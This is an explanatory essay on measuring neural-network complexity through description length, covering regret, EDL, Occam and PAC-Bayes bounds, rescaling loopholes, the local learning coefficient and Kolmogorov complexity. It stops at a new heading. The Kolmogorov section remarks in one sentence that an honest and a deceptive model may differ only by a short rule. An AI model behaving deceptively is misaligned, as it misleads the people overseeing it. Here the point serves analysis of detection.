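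Their experiments test whether regret tracks the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data, as the theorem implies. They trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, varying depth, regularisation and other settings. The Pearson correlation between regret and the gap exceeded 0.9 on both. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.92, and the rank correlations were 0.88 (Spearman) and 0.68 to 0.69 (Kendall). An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a Pearson correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in accuracy. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which cannot bound any length, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they had barely learned their training data.

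The high correlation is not very surprising. The network has not trained on each block before encoding it, so the prequential length per label is an average loss on unseen examples, measured at smaller training sizes. Subtracting the final training loss gives a value very close to the generalization gap. This method doesn't require a separate test set.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines excess description length (EDL) as the prequential length minus the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same number of new labels. If the final network needs 0.3 bits per new label in the example, EDL is 922 − 300 = 622 bits.

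The difference is clear with random labels. The first 500 don't help to predict the next 500, so sending 1,000 of them takes about 3,322 bits. A large network can still memorise them all by the end, so the regret is also about 3,322 bits. New random labels also take 3.32 bits each, so EDL is about zero. EDL can be negative if training goes on so long that the network gets worse on new data.

EDL is an average over the test distribution, so rules that rarely apply barely affect it. A rule that applies to one input in a thousand and saves one bit on each adds only 0.001 bits per example, however important those inputs are.

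### What Alice and Bob already share

All these lengths assume that Bob has a good deal before the first bit arrives.

| Code | What Alice sends | What Bob already has |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part | Weights, then labels | Inputs, architecture, code for the weights |
| Variational | One random draw of the weights, then labels | Inputs, architecture, prior, training program |
| Prequential | Labels | Inputs, architecture, initial weights, optimiser and its settings, random seed |

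The 45,300-bit prequential message leaves out the inputs, and the CIFAR-10 training images take about 1.2 billion bits uncompressed. This omission makes sense if the aim is to measure what a network has learned about labels, but it means that 45,300 bits is not the size of a file containing the whole dataset.

Specifying the architecture usually takes few bits. Picking one design from a list of a million takes only 20. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on recursive language models, count these bits explicitly, adding the length of the shortest program that specifies the architecture to a fixed number of bits per weight. The prior can matter more. Hinton and van Camp used a mixture of five bell curves with 14 adjustable numbers, which they fitted to the same weights the prior was supposed to encode. They did not count the bits needed to send those numbers. At 8 bits each, that would have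 been 112 bits, about one for every training example.

Somebody could cheat the prequential code completely through the choice of initial weights. If Alice and Bob agree to start from the finished network, all 1,000 labels in the example take 50 bits in total and the regret is zero, because the model is now part of the side information, which the code doesn't count. The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever someone starts from a network already trained on similar data. The labels take fewer bits, but the message no longer includes the information the network gained from its earlier training.

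Donoway and colleagues apply this to a pretrained language model, so that EDL counts only what further training adds. If the model already has an ability that it doesn't readily show, a few examples should be enough to bring it out, and EDL should be small compared with the improvement. Teaching a new ability should take many more bits. They report that when further training updates only a small set of parameters, performance begins to suffer at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter if the ability was already there, and above 1 bit if it was new. Training a model on multiplication beforehand reduced the information that a related task required by a factor of 10 to 100. These results come from their companion experiments, and the thresholds have no theoretical explanation so far. EDL also changes with the learning rate and other training settings, so comparisons between models only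 make sense if those settings stay fixed.

### From code length to test error

A short description also gives a guarantee about new data. For a single model chosen before anyone sees the examples, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on n independent examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

A learner picks its model after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. Suppose we accept a total probability of failure δ. A model with a codeword of L bits gets a share of δ · 2^(−L), and by Kraft's inequality the shares add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

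test error − training error ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a model of 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.059. (If it makes no training errors, the bound without the square root applies and gives 0.007.) A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 3.2 million bits, and the formula gives 1.05, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound becomes uninformative at about 2.9 bits of model per training example. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the model has to stay below 0.03 bits per example.

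This is why the bound is hard to use on language models. Seven billion weights of 16 bits make 112 billion bits, which would take about 3.9 trillion independent examples for a gap of 0.1. Even a model under the 16-megabyte cap of the Parameter Golf contest would need 4.4 billion. A useful guarantee for a large language model therefore needs a description far shorter than its weight file. Words in the same document are not independent, so the number of words in the training text overstates n. Hoeffding's inequality also requires a loss with an upper limit, and the usual loss for language models has none, so a limit has to be imposed, for example by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction.

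Noisy weights are one way to get a shorter description. The PAC-Bayes bound replaces the codeword with the KL cost of the variational code. If KL is the total in bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test error − average training error ≤ √((KL · ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Suppose the 100,000 weights can be noisy enough that each takes only 0.1 bits to describe on average. The total is then 10,000 bits and the bound is again 0.059, even though the network's weight file takes 3.2 million bits. The bound applies to averages over networks drawn at random from Q, so it doesn't automatically cover the single network at the centre of the bell curves.

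Both bounds require a code or prior chosen without using the training labels. Otherwise the shares of δ are meaningless. Suppose we give the one-bit codeword "1" to a lookup table after it has memorised a million random labels. Its training error is zero and L = 1, so the Occam formula would give an error bound below 0.14% on new examples, even though the table can only guess their labels. Alice may try several codes if her message identifies the one she used, which adds 4 bits for a choice among 16.

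The same requirement is a problem for regret, because the code of Yang, Shi and colleagues depends on the training inputs and so changes with the division of the data into training and test sets. To get a valid prior, they include the division in the description along with the weights. With 10 training and 10 test examples, there are 184,756 equally likely divisions, so any result that can occur has a probability of at least 1/184,756. Their bound for deterministic training excludes only results less likely than that, so it excludes nothing, whatever the regret. The same is true for training and test sets of any size. This step affects the guarantee about test error, but not the link between regret and the description length of the weights.

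### When the test data come from elsewhere

The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. The planted cue in the experiment by Yang and colleagues broke that assumption. They also give a simpler case, in which a learner has to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and trains on every string of up to four digits. Of those strings, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" may well be shorter than the real rule and is right on every training string, but it rejects every longer string that qualifies.

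They found a similar failure in trained networks. One network learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions by writing out all the steps in a single sequence. It got almost every answer right on sequences no longer than the longest in training. Its accuracy fell to 79% on sequences up to 25% longer, and to 24.5% on those between 25% and 50% longer. A second network, which was given only the part of the calculation it was working on, stayed above 99% in both ranges.

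Whether a preference for short codes leads to such shortcuts also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with the two-part code. The cost of a rule is fixed, while the bits that it wastes on badly predicted labels grow with the number of examples. Take the task of telling water birds from land birds in photographs that come from several collections, with invented costs:

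| Rule | Bits for the rule | Wasted bits per label | Total at 1,000 labels | Total at 10,000 | Total at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for water in the background | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Look at the bird | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Look at the bird, and work out which collection the photograph came from | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With 1,000 labels, the shortest message uses the background to predict them, which fails on a duck in a field. With 10,000, it uses the bird itself. With 100,000, there are enough labels that including the quirks of each photo collection makes the message shorter, but rules based on those quirks fail on photographs from a new collection. In this example, a learner would choose the bird rule, which works everywhere, only if it had between 2,250 and 40,000 labels.

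Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits to which they had added misleading colours and watermarks, using prequential codes to estimate how many bits each rule requires. As the training set grew, the networks switched from one cue to another in the same order as the shortest two-part code. However, the images were small, and the researchers had set the strength of every cue themselves.

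## Different weights that compute the same function

The one-unit network v · max(0, w · x) computes the same function when (w, v) is (1, 1) as when it is (10, 0.1), but the two settings get different scores under many penalties. Larger networks have many more equivalent settings.

### Changes that leave the function alone

In a network with one hidden layer, swapping any two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. If the units use ReLU, max(0, ·), so does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, which can turn (1, 1) into (10, 0.1). A unit can also be split into duplicates whose outgoing weights add up to the original. A network can also have dead units, which don't affect the output because their outgoing weights are zero.

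Units that use tanh, an S-shaped curve, don't allow rescaling. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Sussmann proved in 1992 that for almost all tanh networks with one hidden layer, swapping units and flipping signs are the only changes that preserve both the function and the number of units (cited in Farrugia-Roberts, 2023, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*).

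Swaps and rescalings waste few bits. A layer of 1,000 units has 1000! possible orders, and specifying one takes about 8,500 bits. If the network also has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it has two million weights, which take 32 million bits at 16 bits each. Rescaling leaves one direction free per hidden unit, or 1,000 out of two million. Duplicates and dead units can waste much more. Rescaling still matters because it can change the size of individual weights without limit, and many penalties depend on that size.

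### What a norm penalty charges for

Take the one-unit network and let s be the slope it has to produce, so w · v = s, with both weights positive. The sum of squares is

w² + v² = (w − v)² + 2s

The first term is zero when w = v, so the lowest possible value is 2s. Another common penalty, the sum of absolute values, obeys a similar identity:

(|w| + |v|)² = (|w| − |v|)² + 4s

Its lowest value is 2√s, again at w = v. For a slope of 1, both minima are 2, at (1, 1). Once training has made w and v equal, the penalty depends only on their product, so it penalizes the steepness of the function regardless of how the weights were first written.

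With several units side by side, each contributing a slope sᵢ, the minimum becomes 2(s₁ + s₂ + …) for the sum of squares and 2(√s₁ + √s₂ + …) for the sum of absolute values. A single unit with slope 1 has a minimum penalty of 2 in both cases. Splitting that slope evenly among 100 units leaves the sum of squares at 2 but raises the sum of absolute values to 20. The sum of absolute values therefore favors a single unit, while the sum of squares doesn't penalize the 99 superfluous ones.

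A developer who can choose the depth has another way out. In a chain of ten one-unit layers, the smallest sum of squares for a slope of s is 10 · s^(1/5). For a slope of 1,000 that is about 40, against 2,000 for the original network with two weights. The chain stores five times as many numbers and pays a fiftieth of the penalty. (For a slope of 1 it pays more, 10 instead of 2.)

Some designs make a penalty on weight size ineffective. Weight normalisation replaces a vector of weights with g · u/‖u‖, where the number g sets its length and the vector u sets only its direction. Multiplying u by 0.001 leaves the function unchanged but cuts the sum of squares of u by a factor of a million. A penalty on u alone therefore does not favour any function over another.

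### Sharp and flat minima

Many researchers have judged a trained network's simplicity by the shape of the loss around it. If the loss barely rises when the weights change slightly, the minimum is flat and the weights can be stored with less precision. Networks at flat minima should then have short descriptions and do well on new data, by the same argument as for noisy weights.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling defeats most versions of this idea. Suppose the right slope for the one-unit network is 1 and the excess loss is ½(wv − 1)². The curvature in the steepest direction at any minimum is then w² + v², which is also the sum-of-squares penalty. It is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The paper proved more generally that in ReLU networks, any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent one with curvature as high as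 you like. In deep networks, rescaling can make the loss sharp in many directions at once.

Other definitions of flatness also failed. One takes the volume of the connected region where the loss stays within a tolerance. For the one-unit network, that region is a strip around the curve wv = 1. The strip gets thinner as w grows, but its total area is infinite, so every minimum is infinitely flat by this definition. Another definition takes the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. If that distance is 0.1, we can rescale the network to (0.1, 10), which is close enough to include the point (0, 10), where the output is zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample by rescaling alone for a version that searches only a random subset of directions, but they could with weight normalisation.

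Measuring changes in each weight relative to the weight's own size, as several later definitions of sharpness do, removes the effect of rescaling but not the effect of splitting a unit into duplicates. In the example, this multiplies the curvature for each weight by the square of that weight, which gives w²v² + v²w² = 2s² for every rescaling. But if k duplicates each contribute a slope of 1/k, the total slope is 1 and the same formula gives 2/k instead of 2. A developer can therefore make the measured sharpness as small as desired by adding duplicates that leave the function unchanged.

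A definition of flatness without such loopholes would still not guarantee good predictions. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and found three cases. In the first, flatness provably implies good performance on new data. In the second, some of the flattest models generalise badly, and training methods designed to reach flat minima also fail. In the third, some of the flattest models again generalise badly, but the same methods still produce models that generalise well, so flatness can't be the whole explanation for their success.

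### Penalties on activations

The same loophole exists when a penalty applies to a network's internal signals instead of its weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that interpretability researchers train to rewrite another network's internal activity x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It chooses activations fᵢ, none of them negative, and directions dᵢ to minimise

‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + k · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

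The second term is meant to keep most activations at zero. But if training halves every activation and doubles the length of every direction, the sum stays the same and the penalty halves. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as you like without setting any activation to zero. Researchers therefore fix the length of each direction at 1. Penalizing fᵢ times the length of dᵢ also works, because rescaling doesn't change that product.

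The fixed length stops the evasion but leaves a bias. If only one direction is active and its correct activation is a, training minimises (a − f)² + k · f, which is smallest at f = a − k/2. With a = 1 and k = 0.2, the autoencoder's activation is 0.9. The penalty therefore shrinks correct activations as well as removing small ones.

A normalisation layer can undo a penalty in a less obvious way. In 2022, the AI developer Anthropic tested an activation function called SoLU, which was meant to make individual units easier to interpret by discouraging the network from spreading information over many of them. SoLU multiplies each unit's input by that unit's share of a total in which large inputs count exponentially more. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) come out nearly intact, as about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 0, 0) shrinks to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Anthropic found that a normalisation layer placed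 after SoLU let the model restore what the activation had suppressed. The layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), so for this pattern the suppression has no effect on the rest of the network.

### The smallest equivalent network

Instead of repairing penalties one by one, we could replace each network by the smallest one that computes the same function and measure that. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that finds the network with the fewest units. A unit contributes a · tanh(bx + c) to the output, and it is superfluous in four cases: a is zero, b is zero, another unit has the same b and c, or another unit has the same b and c with both signs reversed. Here is an example with five units:

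| Unit | a | b | c | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 tanh(x) |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 tanh(x) |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −tanh(x) |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3.81, whatever x is |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The sum is 4 tanh(x) + 3.81, so one unit and a constant replace all five units, and 4 parameters replace 16. The algorithm folds constant units into the output, merges units that match, and deletes merged units whose outgoing weights cancel. For h units, this takes little longer than sorting a list of length h. The result has none of the four redundancies, so by Sussmann's theorem no network with fewer units computes the same function.

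But if the incoming weight of unit 2 changes by even a millionth, the unit no longer matches unit 1 exactly, and the algorithm keeps both. Only a vanishingly small fraction of all weight settings is exactly redundant, though training doesn't pick settings at random. Farrugia-Roberts therefore also considers the smallest network that computes exactly the same function as some nearby setting, where each weight may differ from the original by up to ε.

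That problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The hard part is deciding which units to merge. Each unit's b and c are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and a group of units can merge if one square with sides of 2ε covers all their points. Finding the smallest network therefore includes finding the fewest squares that cover all the points. Farrugia-Roberts proves that this is hard by turning each logical formula into a pattern of points that has a small enough cover only if the formula can be true.

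A simple method gives an upper bound. It goes through the units in order, adds each to an existing group if it lies within ε of the group's first member, and otherwise starts a new group. For example, if ε is 0.1 and three units have the same c and b equal to 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, all three could move to 1.1 and merge. In that order, the method groups the first two and leaves the third alone. If the unit with 1.1 comes first, it finds one group. This measure of size can therefore change when two units swap places, even though the swap leaves the function unchanged.

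The hardness result concerns the worst case, and Farrugia-Roberts cautions that practical methods often do well on NP-complete problems. The architecture is a more serious limit. Deeper networks have the same redundancies within each layer, plus others that span several layers, and nobody has a complete list. Two networks can also compute nearly the same function with very different weights, which a search of nearby weights will miss.

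### Complexity as volume

Another approach measures the volume V(ε) of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum. If the surrounding region has volume 1, locating this set takes −log₂ V(ε) bits, so a larger volume gives a shorter description.

In a regular model, the loss near a minimum is shaped like a bowl. In one dimension, a loss of w² stays below ε over an interval of width 2√ε. With d parameters, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). After n observations, the data can't distinguish models whose losses differ by much less than 1/n, so the sensible tolerance is about 1/n. The description then takes

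(d/2) · log n

plus a constant. This is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

Neural networks have valleys where regular models have bowls. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use a result from singular learning theory, the theory of such models that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Near a minimum, as ε becomes small,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

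The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (It has nothing to do with the λ that sets the strength of a penalty.) The whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Setting ε to 1/n again gives a cost of

λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n

plus a constant. For a bowl, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the old formula returns. In the usual case of m = 1, halving an already small tolerance adds λ bits to the description.

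The one-unit network has two parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 1. But around (1, 1), the loss rises only when the product wv changes. The good weights form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. With 1,000 observations, the penalty is 5 bits instead of 10. If the right slope is 0, the excess loss is proportional to w²v², and the good weights around (0, 0) form a cross along the two axes. Apart from smaller terms, its area is proportional to √ε · log(1/ε), so λ is still ½ but m is 2. The extra term reduces the penalty by about 3 bits at n = 1,000.

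A loss can also be flatter around its minimum than any quadratic. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is ¼. The rank of the Fisher matrix, which Sun and Nielsen proposed counting, is also unchanged by smooth reparametrisation, but it doesn't capture such differences in flatness. The rank is zero both at the minimum of a loss like w⁴ and for a weight that has no effect at all, while λ is ¼ for the first and 0 for the second.

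Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) constructed an actual code with these lengths in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Alice and Bob share the architecture and a finite list of candidate models, dense enough that every model the network can express is close to one on the list. Each candidate gets a codeword of length log(total volume of weights / volume of weights that come close to it). Alice sends the codeword of the best candidate and then the data. A finer list would describe the data better but need longer codewords, and the best compromise is a spacing of about 1/n. The whole message then exceeds the shortest possible average by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded amount. The proof assumes independent observations and a network that can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Text satisfies neither condition well. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each stretch of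 text that a model reads at once as a single observation.

Minima of a neural network can differ in λ, unlike those of a regular model, so the leading term can separate two solutions of the same network. Which solution is better depends on the amount of data. Suppose one has λ = 100 and another has λ = 300 but encodes each observation in 0.02 fewer bits. At 100,000 observations, the second saves 2,000 bits on the data but takes about 3,300 more to describe. At a million, it saves 20,000 and takes about 4,000 more. The second becomes better at about 174,000 observations.

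### What survives rescaling

Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, including rescaling and swapping units. But the constant c can change. For example, the strip of good weights is about seven times narrower around (10, 0.1) than around (1, 1), which adds a fixed 2.8 bits to the description, however small the tolerance. Measuring only a small neighbourhood also avoids the infinite areas that made every minimum equally flat.

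Rounding to a fixed grid works less well, because the error depends on which of the equivalent weights the network uses. On a grid with steps of 0.01, rounding moves a weight by up to 0.005. This changes the slope by at most about 1% near (1, 1), but can change it by 5% near (10, 0.1). The equivalent weights (1000, 0.001) round to (1000, 0), so the network outputs zero for every input.

| Measure | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | Two units, each (1, 0.5) |
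|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of squares | 2 | 100.01 | 2.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 10.1 | 3 |
| Steepest curvature | 2 | 100.01 | 2.5 |
| Curvature relative to weight size | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest slope error on a 0.01 grid | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| λ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The exponent λ is the only measure in the table with the same value for all three networks, but it can still differ between networks that compute the same function. Adding a dead unit, with an outgoing weight of 0, to the network (1, 1) leaves its function as max(0, x), but the effect on λ depends on the unit's incoming weight. If that weight is 1, λ remains ½, because changing the new outgoing weight only alters the slope for positive x, and the first unit can compensate. If the incoming weight is −1, any change to the outgoing weight produces a nonzero output for negative x, which no other weight can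 cancel. The loss then rises in a second direction, and λ is 1. A developer could therefore halve the measured complexity by changing the incoming weight from −1 to 1, without changing the function. The theorem doesn't cover this pair of networks, because no smooth, invertible change of variables connects their neighbourhoods.

### Estimating the exponent

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate it by starting at the trained weights and taking a random walk. Each step combines an ordinary training update, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

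nβ · (average loss on the walk − loss at the start)

where nβ is a setting that controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. The formula works because each direction in which the loss is a bowl raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), and so adds ½ to the estimate. A direction with a loss like w⁴ adds ¼, and a direction with no effect adds nothing.

The method estimated λ accurately for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks have no nonlinear steps, and they are a rare case in which mathematicians know the true λ. The true λ is unknown for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but the estimates moved in a sensible direction. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and improved accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks had reached a training loss of about zero. A stronger sum-of-squares penalty also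 lowered the estimate.

Rescaling the weights can change the estimate even though it leaves the exponent unchanged, because the noise and the pull towards the starting weights both depend on ordinary distance between weights. Lau and colleagues report an experiment in which the estimate stayed the same under rescaling, as the theory requires. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures the local volume directly. It counts weights as good when their outputs stay close to those of the trained network, which also works far from a minimum, and it needs only a few samples.

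### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether networks with a higher λ are harder to compress. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at many points in training. To quantise a model, they clipped its weights to the range from −m to m, divided that range into n_q equal intervals, and rounded every weight to the grid. They chose m to keep the damage small, then looked for the smallest n_q that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

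That tolerance is generous. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it allows the rounded model's probability for the correct next token to fall to about 61% of the original's, on a geometric average. They chose 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply at about that point, and other tolerances gave similar curves.

For every model, the critical n_q rose linearly with the estimated λ over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 or more (1 would be a perfect fit). Urdshals and colleagues fitted only checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from training steps 2,000 to 90,000, because the original runs seemed unstable after that. They also dropped the last of these for the models with 14 and 70 million parameters, where their quantisation method failed. Their plots include further points that the fits leave out, and the R² values are little evidence of how well a line would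 describe those.

Training time is another problem. Both λ and the critical n_q generally increased as training went on, and plotting n_q against the training step gave curves of similar shape. Any quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate with n_q to some extent. The relationship was also looser for other kinds of compression:

| Method | Relation to estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with m chosen to limit damage | Straight line over part of training |
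| Rounding, with m set to the largest weight | Rising, but a worse fit to a line |
| Replacing matrices by products of smaller ones | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
| The same amount of noise for every weight | No clear pattern |
| Removing attention heads (components that move information between tokens) | Too irregular to plot |

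The link between theory and rounding is also informal. Urdshals and colleagues require the volume of one grid cell to be no larger than V(ε), which leads to

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

A cell can satisfy this condition and still extend beyond a narrow valley. For the one-unit network, with λ = ½ and d = 2, the formula gives 4 bits per weight at a tolerance of 1/65,536. Rounding each weight to its nearest grid point takes about 8 bits, because the slope has to be accurate to about 1/256. Four bits would be enough only if a method could search along the valley for a grid point that works. The formula also makes the number of bits, log₂ n_q, linear in λ, while the reported straight lines are for n_q itself, though the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

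The absolute values of λ are the weakest part. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. At a tolerance of 0.5, a few hundred bits would be enough to describe an entire language model by the formula, but the actual rounding used at least one bit per weight. Exact rescaling symmetries can't explain such low values, since they free only one direction per unit. Urdshals and colleagues list these values among the serious problems with current practice. The estimates also change with β, and the only setting that theory supports couldn't be used because it made the walks unstable. The researchers therefore mainly compared checkpoints of one model at fixed settings, assuming that the choice of β doesn't distort such comparisons. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end processor.

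The experiments support the claim that λ and resistance to rounding rise together within a training run. The present estimates can't set a firm lower limit on the number of bits a particular capability needs. Urdshals and colleagues hope that later work will provide such limits, which would help in deciding how to protect model weights from theft.

### Simple is not the same as short

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not measure the length of a program. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of both papers on the coefficient, argues this with the example of a computer that sometimes misreads the bits of the program it runs. Each bit's chance of being misread is an adjustable parameter, and the best value for every parameter is zero.

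If a single misread of some bit spoils the output, and the program misreads that bit with probability e, then the output is wrong with probability proportional to e. Under a squared loss, the excess loss is proportional to e², so the bit adds ½ to λ. If the program instead runs its calculation three times and takes a majority vote, the output is wrong only if at least two runs fail, which has probability proportional to e². The excess loss is then proportional to e⁴, and the bit adds only ¼. Murfet proves that a bit protected against s misreads adds at most 1/(s + 2).

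An unprotected program of 1,000 bits would have λ = 500. If the voting instructions add 100 bits, the protected program has 1,100 bits, but its λ is at most 250 + 50 = 300. The protected program is longer and takes three times as long to run, but it is much simpler as measured by λ, so selecting for low λ would favor it over the shorter program with the same output.

Murfet's result concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible parameters by how well they explain the data. Ordinary training follows a single path through the weights, and nobody knows whether it also favors error correction. Murfet suggests looking at backup heads, which are attention heads in some language models that take over when another head stops working.

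## The shortest program that produces a trained model

In Murfet's example, a program of 1,000 bits and a program of 1,100 bits produce the same output. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the shortest program there is. For an object x, such as a file of weights,

K(x) = length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the trained model on a fixed universal machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. The programs form a prefix code, so Kraft's inequality applies. Because K is a minimum over all descriptions, describing the same model more cleverly can't lower it, so a penalty on K would rule out the most common kind of evasion. But K depends on the programming language, and no program can calculate it in general.

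### Changing the language

The invariance theorem limits how much the language matters. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter for B, written in A, that is c bits long. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program that outputs x and is c bits longer than the B program. The same interpreter works for every x, so c doesn't depend on x. An interpreter for A written in B gives the inequality in the other direction.

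*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes Kolmogorov's 1965 discussion of the size of the constant, in which he guessed that reasonable languages would give estimates that "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". If he was right, the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unambiguous.

Comparisons between two models are less reliable because they can depend on the choice of language. Suppose two languages never differ by more than 500 bits on any object. If model M is at least 1,001 bits simpler than model N in one language, it is also simpler in the other, because each figure can shift by at most 500. If M is only 200 bits simpler, the other language may reverse the order. A thousand bits is tiny compared with a weight file of 128 billion bits, but two large models can share almost their entire program and differ in one short rule. An honest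 model and a deceptive one may well differ in this way.

The constant in the invariance theorem can also be enormous. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a language that matches an ordinary one, except that one very short program makes it run a long program that outputs a chosen string. Such a language exists for any string or model. This is the same trick as giving one model the codeword 1. The theorem still holds, but its constant has to cover the length of an interpreter that contains the model.

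One reply is to choose a language that nobody could have rigged. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* mentions John Tromp's work with combinators, a language built from three operations called S, K and I. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out one language "without explicit arbitrariness". Another reply is that the choice matters less as objects grow, but *LT²C²* (2013) points out that the constant is a fundamental problem for short sequences. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares the reference machine to a computer's native assembly language. Assembly language is a natural choice for a programmer, but that doesn't show that hypotheses with short descriptions in it are more likely to be true.

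The Occam bound on test error requires only a language fixed in advance, and choosing a bad one only makes the bound looser. The claim that a model is simple in itself needs further justification, which none of these replies provides.

### Weights, function or task

The length of the shortest program depends on whether "the model" means the exact weights, the function they compute, or any function that does the job well enough. Suppose a network has one working unit that computes max(0, x) and a million dead units, each with an outgoing weight of zero and an incoming weight of 16 random bits. The shortest program that outputs the weight file is almost certainly about 16 million bits long, because the chance that a random string has a program at least c bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(−c). A program that computes the same function needs only one line of code. If nine inputs in ten are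 positive and 90% accuracy is enough, the program can just return x.

A program that outputs the weights, combined with a fixed program that runs the network, computes the network's function. So the function's complexity is at most that of the weights plus a constant, and it can be far lower. A penalty on the complexity of the exact weights would increase with every random digit in the weights of dead units, even though those digits don't affect the function.

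Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the loosest version. A task consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. Lowering δ never raises the complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the special case in which the task has no input and x is the only acceptable answer.

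### The training run as a program

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes. The program that trained it, including the random seed, may take a megabyte. Running that program again with the same data should produce the same weights, so

K(weights) ≤ code + seed + data + a constant

Whether this is a short description depends on the data. Here are rough figures for SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion weights. The data and zip figures follow Vergara-Browne and colleagues, and the size of the code is a guess.

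| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Training code and seed | 1 MB |
| Weights, 16 bits each | 6 GB |
| Weights after zip compression | 4.8 GB |
| Text for the main stage of training | 32 TB |

Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the training text would take over 500 times as many bits as the weights. The training recipe is short only for a receiver who already has the text as side information.

A game player that trains against itself needs no such data. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that the rules and the training algorithm are both simple to describe, although the weights take up megabytes and play better than any human. The rules, algorithm and seed together give an upper bound on the complexity of those weights. By this measure, AlphaZero is hardly more complex than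 a beginner's chess program with a training loop. Finzi and colleagues object that this leaves out what the system learned over thousands of hours on specialised processors. The objection seems right if complexity is supposed to track ability, because K does not count computation.

### Getting the same weights twice

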